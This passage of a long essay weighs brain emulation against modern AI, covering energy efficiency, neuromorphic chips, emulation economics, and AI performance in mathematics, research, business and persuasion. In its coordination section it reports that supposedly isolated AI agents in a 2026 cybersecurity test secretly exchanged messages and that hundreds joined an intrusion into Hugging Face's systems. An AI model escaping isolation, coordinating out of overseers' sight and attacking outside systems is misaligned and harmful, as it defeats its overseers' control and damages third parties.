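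Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned the trend in 2025. Ho's rate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient over those eleven years. But when Gundlach's team removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they found that together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other known improvements added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from a single change, the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, from modest in small models to huge in the largest.

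If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the six-year estimate is unreliable, because it assumes steady progress from many small improvements. The gap could close sooner with another change as big as the transformer, or much later without one. Ho's measurements are also based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how well they work.

Ostrovsky finds that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, because AI companies have used these savings to build larger models rather than to reduce their total energy use.

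### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

If the brain were about as efficient as physics allows, no machine could do the same work on much less energy, and even matching the brain's 20 watts would be very hard. Cannell thinks the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for ordinary computers. He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows.

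Cannell starts from Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. He argues that real computers need much more:

- A bit with only 0.02 electronvolts behind it would come out wrong almost half the time. Cutting the errors to about one in 100 takes 0.1 electronvolts, and a really dependable bit takes about one.
- A signal has to pay this price again for every nanometre of wire. For ordinary voltages, that comes to roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is $10^{-15}$ joules), close to what engineers measure in chips. For all the brain's wiring, it comes to about one watt.
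- A synapse does something like a multiplication with continuous quantities. To be as precise as an 8-bit digital multiplication, it needs about 100,000 charged particles to average out the noise, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain.

The total is around a tenth of the 10 watts that Cannell allows for the brain.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes each step. Representing a bit reliably does take more energy, but a computer can in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit, so the unavoidable loss is still 0.02 electronvolts. Physics doesn't require a computer to multiply the way a synapse does, and the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method. There is also no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through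 space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell answered that he only meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, as brains do. Computers that recover it might never be practical, and hardly anyone works on them. This is a reasonable claim about engineering, but much weaker than a law of physics, because it assumes that nobody will invent a better kind of wire or switch.

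The argument about wires has problems even for ordinary technology. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports on a contest for the best technical criticism of the essay. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, objected to treating a wire as a chain of tiny cells that copy a bit from one to the next. In a short wire on a chip, the voltage rises everywhere at almost the same moment, so no copying takes place. Another entry worked out the heat lost in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. If someone feeds in one watt, 0.906 watts turn into heat along the way, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits a second:

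$$\frac{0.906}{1.6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{5}} \approx 6 \times 10^{-17} \text{ joules per bit per millimetre}$$

That is about 0.06 femtojoules, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower bound of 10. The cable shows that his bound isn't a law of nature, though it is far too thick to use inside a chip or a brain. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it but still found much of the essay's discussion of design trade-offs sensible.

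Even if Cannell were right about how much energy each operation takes, a machine that needed fewer operations would still use less energy. He sets this possibility aside and doesn't try to judge how good the brain's learned methods are, though he accepts that brains are very inefficient at multiplying large numbers. His evidence that the brain wastes few steps comes mainly from vision. People can recognise a complex scene in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only about a dozen to a hundred sequential steps. But each step involves a vast number of neurons at once, so a task with few steps can still take many operations. Vision is also very old, and evolution has had much less time to improve the way people do algebra or plan a budget.

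### What evolution had to work with

Some of the brain's limits come from being part of an animal. Its signals travel at up to 100 metres a second and its neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, both around a million times slower than in a computer. Cannell argues that this slowness saves energy. If a brain-like machine used 10 watts at the speed of neurons, it would need 10 kilowatts to run 1,000 times as fast and 10 megawatts to run a million times as fast. He also calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would heat up to about 1,180 kelvin.

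These are good explanations of why animals have slow, fairly large brains, but they don't show that a data centre should copy those features. A data centre doesn't have to fit in a skull or run on food, and engineers can use materials that no cell can make. This doesn't prove that a much better design exists. Laughlin estimates that neurons use at least 100,000 times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum, but nobody knows how much closer to that limit a practical machine could get.

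The philosopher Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the pressure on animals to save energy. She calls a system practically medium independent if there is a description of it that explains everything it is known to do and that people could feasibly run on a completely different material. She thinks the brain does not qualify, unlike a laptop, whose designers made sure that only a few of its physical properties affect what it computes.

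Chirimuuta argues that digital hardware is too wasteful for human-like AI to be feasible. An arm that signals only "up" or "down" sends one bit at a time. Counting every angle would let it signal far more, but the code would then depend on what arms can do and would be hard to transfer to a candle. Digital computers likewise ignore most of what their materials can do, and they use extra energy to keep those properties from interfering. In her view, organisms couldn't spare this energy, so they evolved to use as much of the cell's chemistry as possible. A computer that left the chemistry out would lose abilities, and one that simulated it would need an unfeasible amount of energy. She concludes that the only feasible route is to build with living cells, which is itself unrealistic at present.

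The first half of this argument is plausible and fits the failure of wiring maps to predict how worms behave. The second half is weaker, because a signal can depend on intricate chemistry and still take very little arithmetic to represent, as Carlsmith assumes for neuropeptides. To settle the matter, someone would have to work out how much chemical detail thinking needs and how much computation it would take to simulate that detail. Chirimuuta herself says this work remains to be done.

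Her conclusion also covers only "human-like" machines, by which she means machines that have the full set of human capacities, including consciousness, and get them by approximating the brain's own methods. She allows that digital networks may have, or come to have, an "alien" kind of intelligence that works differently, and that the brain needn't be the most efficient design possible. So her argument is mainly against efficient emulation, and it leaves open how well, or how efficiently, a machine could perform by other means.

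### Neuromorphic chips

Ordinary chips use much of their energy moving data. Cannell estimates that reading $10^{15}$ bits, enough for the synapses of a brain-sized network, from memory three centimetres away takes about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain stores the strength of each synapse in the synapse itself, so only the spikes have to travel. Neuromorphic chips are designed to get the same benefit by keeping memory next to the circuits that do the computing.

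*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of hardware on a standard test, a model of the cortex under one square millimetre of its surface, with about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses. The table shows how much energy each system used to deliver one spike to one synapse.

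| System | Type of hardware | Speed against real time | Nanojoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker 1 (2019) | Neuromorphic | 1 | 601 |
| Two AMD processors (2022) | Ordinary processors | 1.9 | 480 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (2023) | GPU | 3.7 | 74 |
| neuroAIx (2023) | Reconfigurable chips | 20 | 48 |
| Four Graphcore IPUs (2026) | AI chips with memory beside each core | 22.7 | 13 |

The only neuromorphic system in the table used the most energy, partly because of its age. The measurements also aren't strictly comparable, because some include only the chip and others the whole board. But the system that used the least energy was a commercial AI chip that, like neuromorphic hardware, keeps memory next to its processing cores. This brain-like arrangement of memory therefore does seem to help, while spiking circuits may matter less.

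Special-purpose designs also have trouble with realistic networks. SpiNNaker's designers expected time steps of one millisecond. This test requires steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and at first SpiNNaker ran it at a twentieth of real time. Researchers reached real time only by rearranging the work for this particular model. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth can store synapse strengths only with limited precision. BrainScaleS-2, which uses analogue circuits, has 131,072 synapses per chip, so it would take more than 2,000 chips to hold one square millimetre of cortex.

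All of these systems are far less efficient than the brain at this job. If spikes reach the brain's synapses $10^{14}$ times a second, a 20-watt brain uses about 0.0002 nanojoules per delivery, even counting the energy it uses for everything else. The IPUs used 65,000 times as much. At that rate, delivering a human brain's spikes would take 1.3 megawatts. This test measures how well a chip simulates neurons, so it is weak evidence of how well neuromorphic chips would run a language model, which doesn't need to deliver individual spikes.

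### How much does efficiency matter?

A machine could be far less efficient than a brain and still be worth running. One that used 1,000 times as much power would draw 20 kilowatts. At the electricity prices Epoch AI assumes, 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $1.60 to $4 an hour. Chips cost much more than power. At the same prices, the electricity used to train Grok 4 cost $25 million to $62 million, out of an estimated total of $490 million.

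Efficiency matters more for how many machines can run. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the world produces less than 5 terawatts, enough to run about 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each if nobody used power for anything else. At 20 watts each, the same supply would run 250 billion.

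## Could machine minds outperform people in science, business and politics?

A machine that thinks as well as a person could come to outperform people by running faster, working as many copies, or having its design edited or enlarged. Copying is the most certain route, because anyone can copy a program without understanding it. The other routes look harder for an emulation than for ordinary AI. Either kind of machine would still have to wait for laboratories, customers and voters.

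### How fast could an emulation think?

With the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds (100 microseconds), a computer that simulates a brain at $N$ times real time has to finish each step in $100/N$ microseconds, including the time its chips need to exchange spikes.

The LessWrong memo on emulation calculates that a brain emulated on 20,000 GPUs, its central estimate of the hardware needed, could run at about five times real time. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times real time, a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. At five times real time, an emulated engineer could do a year's work in ten weeks, which is useful, but five ordinary engineers could often do the same.

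Spreading the neurons over more chips would reduce the time needed to update them, but not the time messages take to travel between chips. At 100 times real time, each step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message's round trip across the network.

The memo's assumption that all the chips synchronise after every step may be too strict. Schöfmann and colleagues explain that each processor can work alone for as long as the shortest signal delay between processors. If spikes between chips always took at least a millisecond of brain time, the chips would need to exchange them only every ten steps. Nobody knows whether a human brain could be divided among chips in a way that keeps every delay between them that long.

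Special hardware already runs small circuits faster than the memo's limit. The cortical model that ran at 22.7 times real time on four Graphcore chips took about 4.4 microseconds per step. But when Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the chips to eight, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time. Each chip had half as much work, but the neurons were so simple that keeping the data close together mattered more. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as this model, so the result doesn't show that a whole brain could run at such speeds. Researchers hope to reach 100 times real time, partly because they want to simulate learning that takes hours or days.

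Physics would allow much higher speeds. The brain's fastest signals need about a millisecond to cross ten centimetres. In a simulation running at 1,000 times real time, the equivalent delay is a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. A machine the size of a large building could therefore in principle run at that speed, if engineers could make the chips and links fast enough. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that they will, and describes a society of emulations ("ems") whose typical worker runs at 1,000 times human speed. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a company could choose between one fast worker and many slow ones.

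### What copying would do to wages and growth

Hanson's economy depends more on copying than on speed. An employer trains one em for a job and copies it as often as needed. He explained to Gizmodo what competition would do to the wage $w$ for each type of job:

$$w \approx h + \frac{T}{n} + p$$

Here $h$ is the cost of running the hardware, $T$ is the cost of training an em for the job, $n$ is the number of trained copies, and $p$ is the extra amount needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If training costs $500,000 and the employer makes 10,000 copies, each copy has to earn back only $50. People also need food and housing, so they couldn't live on such wages once hardware was cheap.

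Hanson thinks that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once emulations of only 1,000 people were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. But he assumes that emulations are cheap. At today's chip prices, an emulation would cost far more per hour than the professional it replaced, so nobody would make a million of them.

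He estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks. He gets this figure from the time factories now take to produce their own mass in goods, and from how much growth sped up when farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming. Growth would speed up mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. He doesn't think running ems faster would add much.

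An economy that doubled every three weeks would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year. Its mines, power stations and ports would have to expand at roughly the same rate, which looks like the weakest part of the forecast. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and slow permitting, while the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years. Human-level AIs would therefore soon become too numerous for the physical equipment they work with.

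A standard textbook model shows what happens then. Output $Y$ depends on capital $K$ and workers $L$:

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

If the number of workers rises 1,000-fold and capital stays the same, output rises only 100-fold, and both output per worker and the wage fall to a tenth of their earlier level. The much faster growth Hanson describes requires capital to keep pace with the number of workers.

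A critic on the economics website Econlib (2016) sharply criticized the method of Hanson's book. Hanson predicts how ems will behave from how people behave, but he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Employers might well choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, in which case we could learn little about ems from most facts about ordinary people. The critic also thinks Hanson exaggerates the difference between ems and other kinds of AI.

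Hanson assumed that when brain emulations arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability. This now looks unlikely, but the economics of copying applies equally to a program that works nothing like a brain.

### Can a copied brain be improved?

Copying a simulated person adds workers, but no copy is cleverer than the original. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to create more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level minds but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't make the children cleverer. Brain emulation has the same problem, since making a copy more accurate doesn't make it cleverer than the original.

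Editing a simulated brain might make it more capable than the person it was copied from. But neurons and synapses aren't labelled by function, and Hanson expects that only a limited set of tweaks would be useful. Enlarging the brain might also help, since it wouldn't have to fit in a skull, but nobody knows where extra neurons should go or what they should connect to. Experiments would be easier than on living people, because an engineer could save a copy, change one thing and compare the two. It might still be wrong to do this to a mind.

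Machine learning is much easier to extend. Engineers have repeatedly trained bigger networks, used more data and changed the learning method. Chalmers thinks that if people reach human-level AI by machine learning, they will probably surpass it soon afterwards by improving the same method.

He then considers whether such improvements could feed on themselves. A more intelligent machine might be better at designing machines, so it could design a still more intelligent one, and so on. This works only if gains in intelligence keep bringing proportionate gains in design ability. Suppose instead that a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on:

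$$1.10 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \cdots \approx 1.21$$

The last machine is only about 21% better than the original, however many generations follow. If every generation improves by 10% instead, the machines are more than twice as good after eight generations. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth, and the answer may depend on the ability in question. Chalmers notes that general intelligence might correlate more closely with scientific ability than with wisdom or happiness. It therefore makes sense to consider science, business and politics separately, using existing AI.

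### Science

Mathematics is where AI has come closest to outperforming experts. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected 43-problem version in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

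AI has also started to solve open problems, which is more impressive than solving test problems whose answers are already known. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, describes an example from May 2026. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when $n$ points lie in a plane. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ could be 0.014. Nine outside researchers signed a companion paper on the proof.

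In August, OpenAI released ten more results in fields that included geometry, group theory and cryptography. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens, or about $200 each. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

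A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The check does not test whether the work meets other scholarly standards. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians objected to the release because they believed it fell short of those standards.

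On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 maths manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) says OpenAI warns that the results it hasn't formalised may contain errors. Outside mathematicians have had hardly any time to examine the papers, so it isn't yet clear how many contain real discoveries.

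The First Proof challenge shows why it makes sense to wait for experts to check AI proofs. In February 2026, an OpenAI model attempted the challenge's ten research-level math problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the attempts were likely correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded from the results that AI wasn't about to replace mathematicians. That was only eight months ago, but the later results have made this conclusion much less safe.

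Most science doesn't begin with a precise problem or end with a proof, so researchers have to choose what to test, decide what would count as an answer, and notice when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work with questions from two unpublished AI papers, whose answers the agents couldn't look up. One question was about how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was designed for.

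Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the expert collaborators surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were similar to the original authors' ideas.

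But the agents gave up on those ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their model budget. Another copy of the model reviewed the drafts and kept rejecting them, often for the same reasons the human experts gave later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the study. The finished papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

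Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but companies have released stronger models since. The results are still good evidence that a machine can be much better at solving stated problems than at judging what to study. Machines may outperform most mathematicians at finding proofs before they can run an ordinary research project.

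### Business

The best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

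METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because few of them are that long. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's tasks are mainly in software, where a program can often score the result, and much of business is messier. The figures also assume a 50% success rate, which would be low for an employee. At that rate, a project that needs five such tasks in a row has only about a 3% chance of being finished if nobody corrects the failures.

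A study of software developers suggests that only part of this ability reaches the market. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Part of the explanation may be that writing code is only one part of making software. Suppose coding takes a share $s$ of the time behind a release, and AI makes it $k$ times as fast while everything else stays the same. Releases then increase by a factor of

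$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

A 180% increase in coding means $k = 2.8$. If coding took 36% of the time, this formula gives 1.3, the 30% increase the study found. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to release it. This is only an illustration, since more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. But it shows how a machine could be far better than people at one part of a job without transforming the whole job.

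Demand for downloads is a different kind of limit, because users have only so much time and money. They don't need three times as many apps just because developers can write that many. A company that automated all its own work would still compete for the same customers.

So far, the evidence in business shows large gains at particular tasks and much smaller ones in finished products. The gap may close if agents take over testing, planning and sales as they took over coding, because each step they take over raises the limit on the overall gain.

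### Politics

Politics depends heavily on persuasion, and AI has out-persuaded human experts in controlled experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with either a person or an AI. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

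The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters also helped choose the topics and had paid time to research them.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
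| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI beat the coached debaters even though they could study its instructions, practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. Of the participants who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

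The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information. In this case, speed was enough to take a machine past human level, but it didn't make its arguments more accurate.

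In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared. A campaign might have to keep talking to the same people to maintain its effect, and outside a paid study it's hard to get people to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

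The experiment also favoured the AI in some ways. People couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were strangers to the participants, whereas a friend or a family doctor starts with trust. The results might be different face to face.

A politician also needs much more than persuasive messages. A minister can sign an order because the law gives the office that power, which even a brilliant adviser lacks. Parties form coalitions by trading favours over years, and each has to trust the others to keep their promises. A bill may fail because one committee chair refuses to schedule a vote, whatever the public thinks. None of the study participants had to give up power, break with a party or answer to voters for changing their minds.

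An AI could still work through people who hold office, by drafting their speeches, planning their negotiations and talking to millions of voters at once. The gain in power might then go mainly to the politicians who use the AI, or to the companies that run it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had the same AI, its supplier could give some of them an advantage by deciding which positions the AI would argue for.

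Very able machine minds would still have ordinary political problems. Hanson thinks that if they had political rights, "one em, one vote" would work badly, presumably because a group could make more voters by copying its members before an election. He suggests weighting votes by speed, which would need intrusive monitoring to enforce. He also thinks that shifting coalitions of "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, may dominate the politics of cities and firms, with high lobbying costs.

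### Does intelligence turn into power?

The main objection to machine dominance is that power depends on more than thinking, and the other inputs often set the pace. A cell culture takes weeks to grow however clever the biologist is, and a clinical trial may have to follow patients for five years. Courts, elections and building permits also have their own schedules. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and trials take up eight of them, a machine that did all the thinking instantly would save two years.

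The usual reply is that machines can work on many things at once. Suppose each experiment takes a year and has a 1% chance of success. A laboratory that runs them one after another would wait about a century on average for a success. A hundred laboratories running different experiments at once would have a 63% chance of at least one success in the first year. The discovery would probably come much sooner, even though each experiment would still take a year. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help even more.

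This reply depends on having a hundred laboratories. Copying a mind doesn't copy its equipment, so machines would have to buy, borrow or build it, and most physical work would initially depend on people. Machines that earned money could pay people to do the work, as companies already do, but owners, regulators and workers would have chances to refuse.

Coordination might be a bigger advantage than numbers. Human organisations lose a lot of effort to rivalry, secrecy and misunderstanding. Copies of one mind start with the same memories and aims, and Hanson expects them to trust each other more than family members do. All the other AIs can also learn what one has learned, through a shared file or a new round of training.

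Some evidence suggests that AI agents can coordinate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They did harm without holding political office or building a coalition. But computer networks suit software unusually well, and success there doesn't show that agents could run a ministry or hold a political majority together.

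Copies also make the same mistakes. A hundred people with different training may catch an error that a hundred copies of one person would all miss. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that could ask other copies for help and criticism. Those copies found many of the faults in the papers, but the agents still did not start again with a better study.

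## Does progress in AI make brain emulation unnecessary?

Whether progress in AI makes brain emulation unnecessary depends on what the emulation is for. AI has made emulation much less attractive as a way to do intellectual work, but an AI that works nothing like a brain can't replace an emulation for someone who wants to study a brain or preserve a particular person.

One use of brain emulation is to argue that machines can match people. This argument requires only that copying a brain be possible, so it would hold even if nobody ever tried. For mathematics and written persuasion, people can now cite AI itself as evidence. The brain remains a good reason to think that machines could also have abilities AI still lacks, such as judging which research question is worth asking.

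### What aircraft show about copying birds

People who consider emulation unnecessary often point out that aeroplanes don't have feathers. Engineers can calculate the lift on a wing without knowing anything about birds:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^2\,S\,C_L$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the area of the wing, and $C_L$ a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and angle. The same formula gives the lift of a metal wing and a feathered one, so a machine can do what an animal does without copying the animal's parts.

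The comparison between AI and aircraft, which fly without copying birds, holds only if somebody knows which principles of intelligence matter. In 1901, two years before their first powered flight, the Wright brothers measured the lift of many small model wings in a wind tunnel. They had a formula for calculating a full-size wing's lift from those measurements, but nobody has a similar formula for intelligence.

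Engineers built language models without a theory of how people reason. They knew how to make a network learn, and much of the models' ability came out of training. Not knowing how reasoning works is therefore a weaker reason to copy the brain than it seemed in 2008. It still makes failure hard to foresee, because nobody can calculate in advance whether a bigger network will learn to run a good research project, the way an aircraft designer can calculate whether a wing will hold up a plane.

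Aircraft also reproduce only some of what birds do. An airliner can't perch on a branch or live on insects, and ornithologists still need birds to study. Schons extends the comparison to brain models, which he thinks are close to the equivalent of reproducing a basic wing flap in a steady wind with no obstacles.

### Which route did people expect to come first?

Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, compared several routes to superintelligence in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014). Programmers could borrow some of the brain's principles, work from mathematics alone, or rely on brute computing force, for instance by simulating evolution. They could also copy a brain, which would need very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory. He didn't claim to know which route would succeed first.

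He doubted that emulation would stay separate from the others. He expected researchers to produce a distorted, roughly human mind before a faithful copy of one. He thought their work would probably lead even earlier to "neuromorphic AI", which uses some of the brain's methods without its biological detail.

AI progress since then looks most like the brute-force route, but with a method that needs much less computation. In the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a summary of part of Bostrom's book, one reader estimates that re-running evolution would take at least $10^{30}$ FLOP/s for a year. That is at least $3 \times 10^{37}$ FLOP, about 60 billion times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. Language models avoided most of that computation by learning from text written by people, whom evolution had already made intelligent. Bostrom disliked brute force because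 developers could succeed without understanding what they had built, and that worry applies to language models too.

The spillover he predicted has mostly gone the other way so far. Neuroscientists use machine learning to trace neurons and fit brain models, while AI companies have taken little from emulation research. Leading AI researchers never expected much from it. In a survey that Bostrom helped to run, participants could choose several approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors chose emulation, but 46% of those surveyed at conferences on general AI did.

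Robin Hanson expected emulations to come first, because he thought it would take centuries to write intelligent software. He asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far the field had come in that time towards human-level ability. According to Hanson, they typically said 5% to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take

$$\frac{20}{0.10} = 200 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{20}{0.05} = 400 \text{ years}$$

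Brain emulation looked quicker than other routes to machine intelligence. Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* says that emulation needs cheap computers, detailed scans and a model of each kind of brain cell, and that all three will probably be good enough within about a century.

Language models didn't change Hanson's mind about emulation. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI and thought emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. He had been through an earlier wave of AI excitement, having left graduate school in physics for the field in the 1980s after reading about impressive demonstrations. He was still presenting his emulation scenario in 2026, in a talk on *The Age of Em*.

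Events have undermined Hanson's ordering much more than Bostrom's comparison. AI can now solve research-level maths problems, but nobody has yet emulated a worm. The informal survey was also a weak basis for a forecast. Its estimates of the percentage of the distance covered towards human level meant little because nobody knew the total distance, and researchers who had spent 20 years on older methods couldn't say how fast a new one would improve.

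Hanson's date for human-level AI could still be right, since he means a machine that matches most people in every intellectual domain. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he doubts progress will come in sudden jumps. But even if the last stage of AI progress is slow, emulation would still have to advance a long way to get ahead.

Even if emulations had come first, they might not have stayed necessary for long. In his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson assumes that AI research advances in step with the economy. If human-level AI required three centuries of progress at today's rate, that would be about 20 doublings of the world economy. If emulations arrived halfway, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months in an economy that emulated workers doubled every month.

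### What an hour of emulated work would cost

The LessWrong memo that estimated 20,000 chips for an emulation also works out what its labour would cost. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so the emulation costs

$$20{,}000 \times \$2 = \$40{,}000 \text{ an hour}$$

An emulation running at five times real time does five hours of work per hour, which lowers the cost of each hour of work from $40,000 to $8,000. A skilled professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much, depending on its speed.

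The multiplication is right, but several of the inputs, which come mostly from appendices that Claude drafted, are favorable to the emulation. A model that kept all its synapses would need about 40,000 chips. Running at five times real time also depends on doing the neurons' arithmetic at half precision. At that speed, each step can last only 20 microseconds, and the chips would need about 22 microseconds to update the neurons at ordinary single precision.

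The memo's timing also assumes that chips run at their full theoretical speed. CerebroSim reached only about 1% of that speed. If an emulation did the same, updating the neurons for each 100-microsecond step of brain time would take 1,100 microseconds instead of 11, so the emulation would run at one eleventh of real time and cost $440,000 per hour of work. An emulation would probably use its chips better than CerebroSim did, because its more detailed neurons would need more arithmetic for each number fetched from memory, but nobody has tested this.

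Emulated workers would presumably need sleep too, and simulating an hour of sleep takes as much computing as simulating an hour of work. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson imagines that most emulations would be "spurs", copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire. An employer could start each spur from a saved copy of a rested worker and avoid paying to simulate sleep.

But falling chip prices would make emulation cheaper. If the price of the necessary hardware halved every two years, emulated labour would cost as little as a skilled worker does now after 11 to 15 years. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and 20 years of price declines at that rate would reduce costs about 1,000-fold.

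| Assumptions | Cost per hour of human-level work |
|---|---|
| 20,000 chips, five times real time | $8,000 |
| 20,000 chips, real time | $40,000 |
| 40,000 chips, real time | $80,000 |
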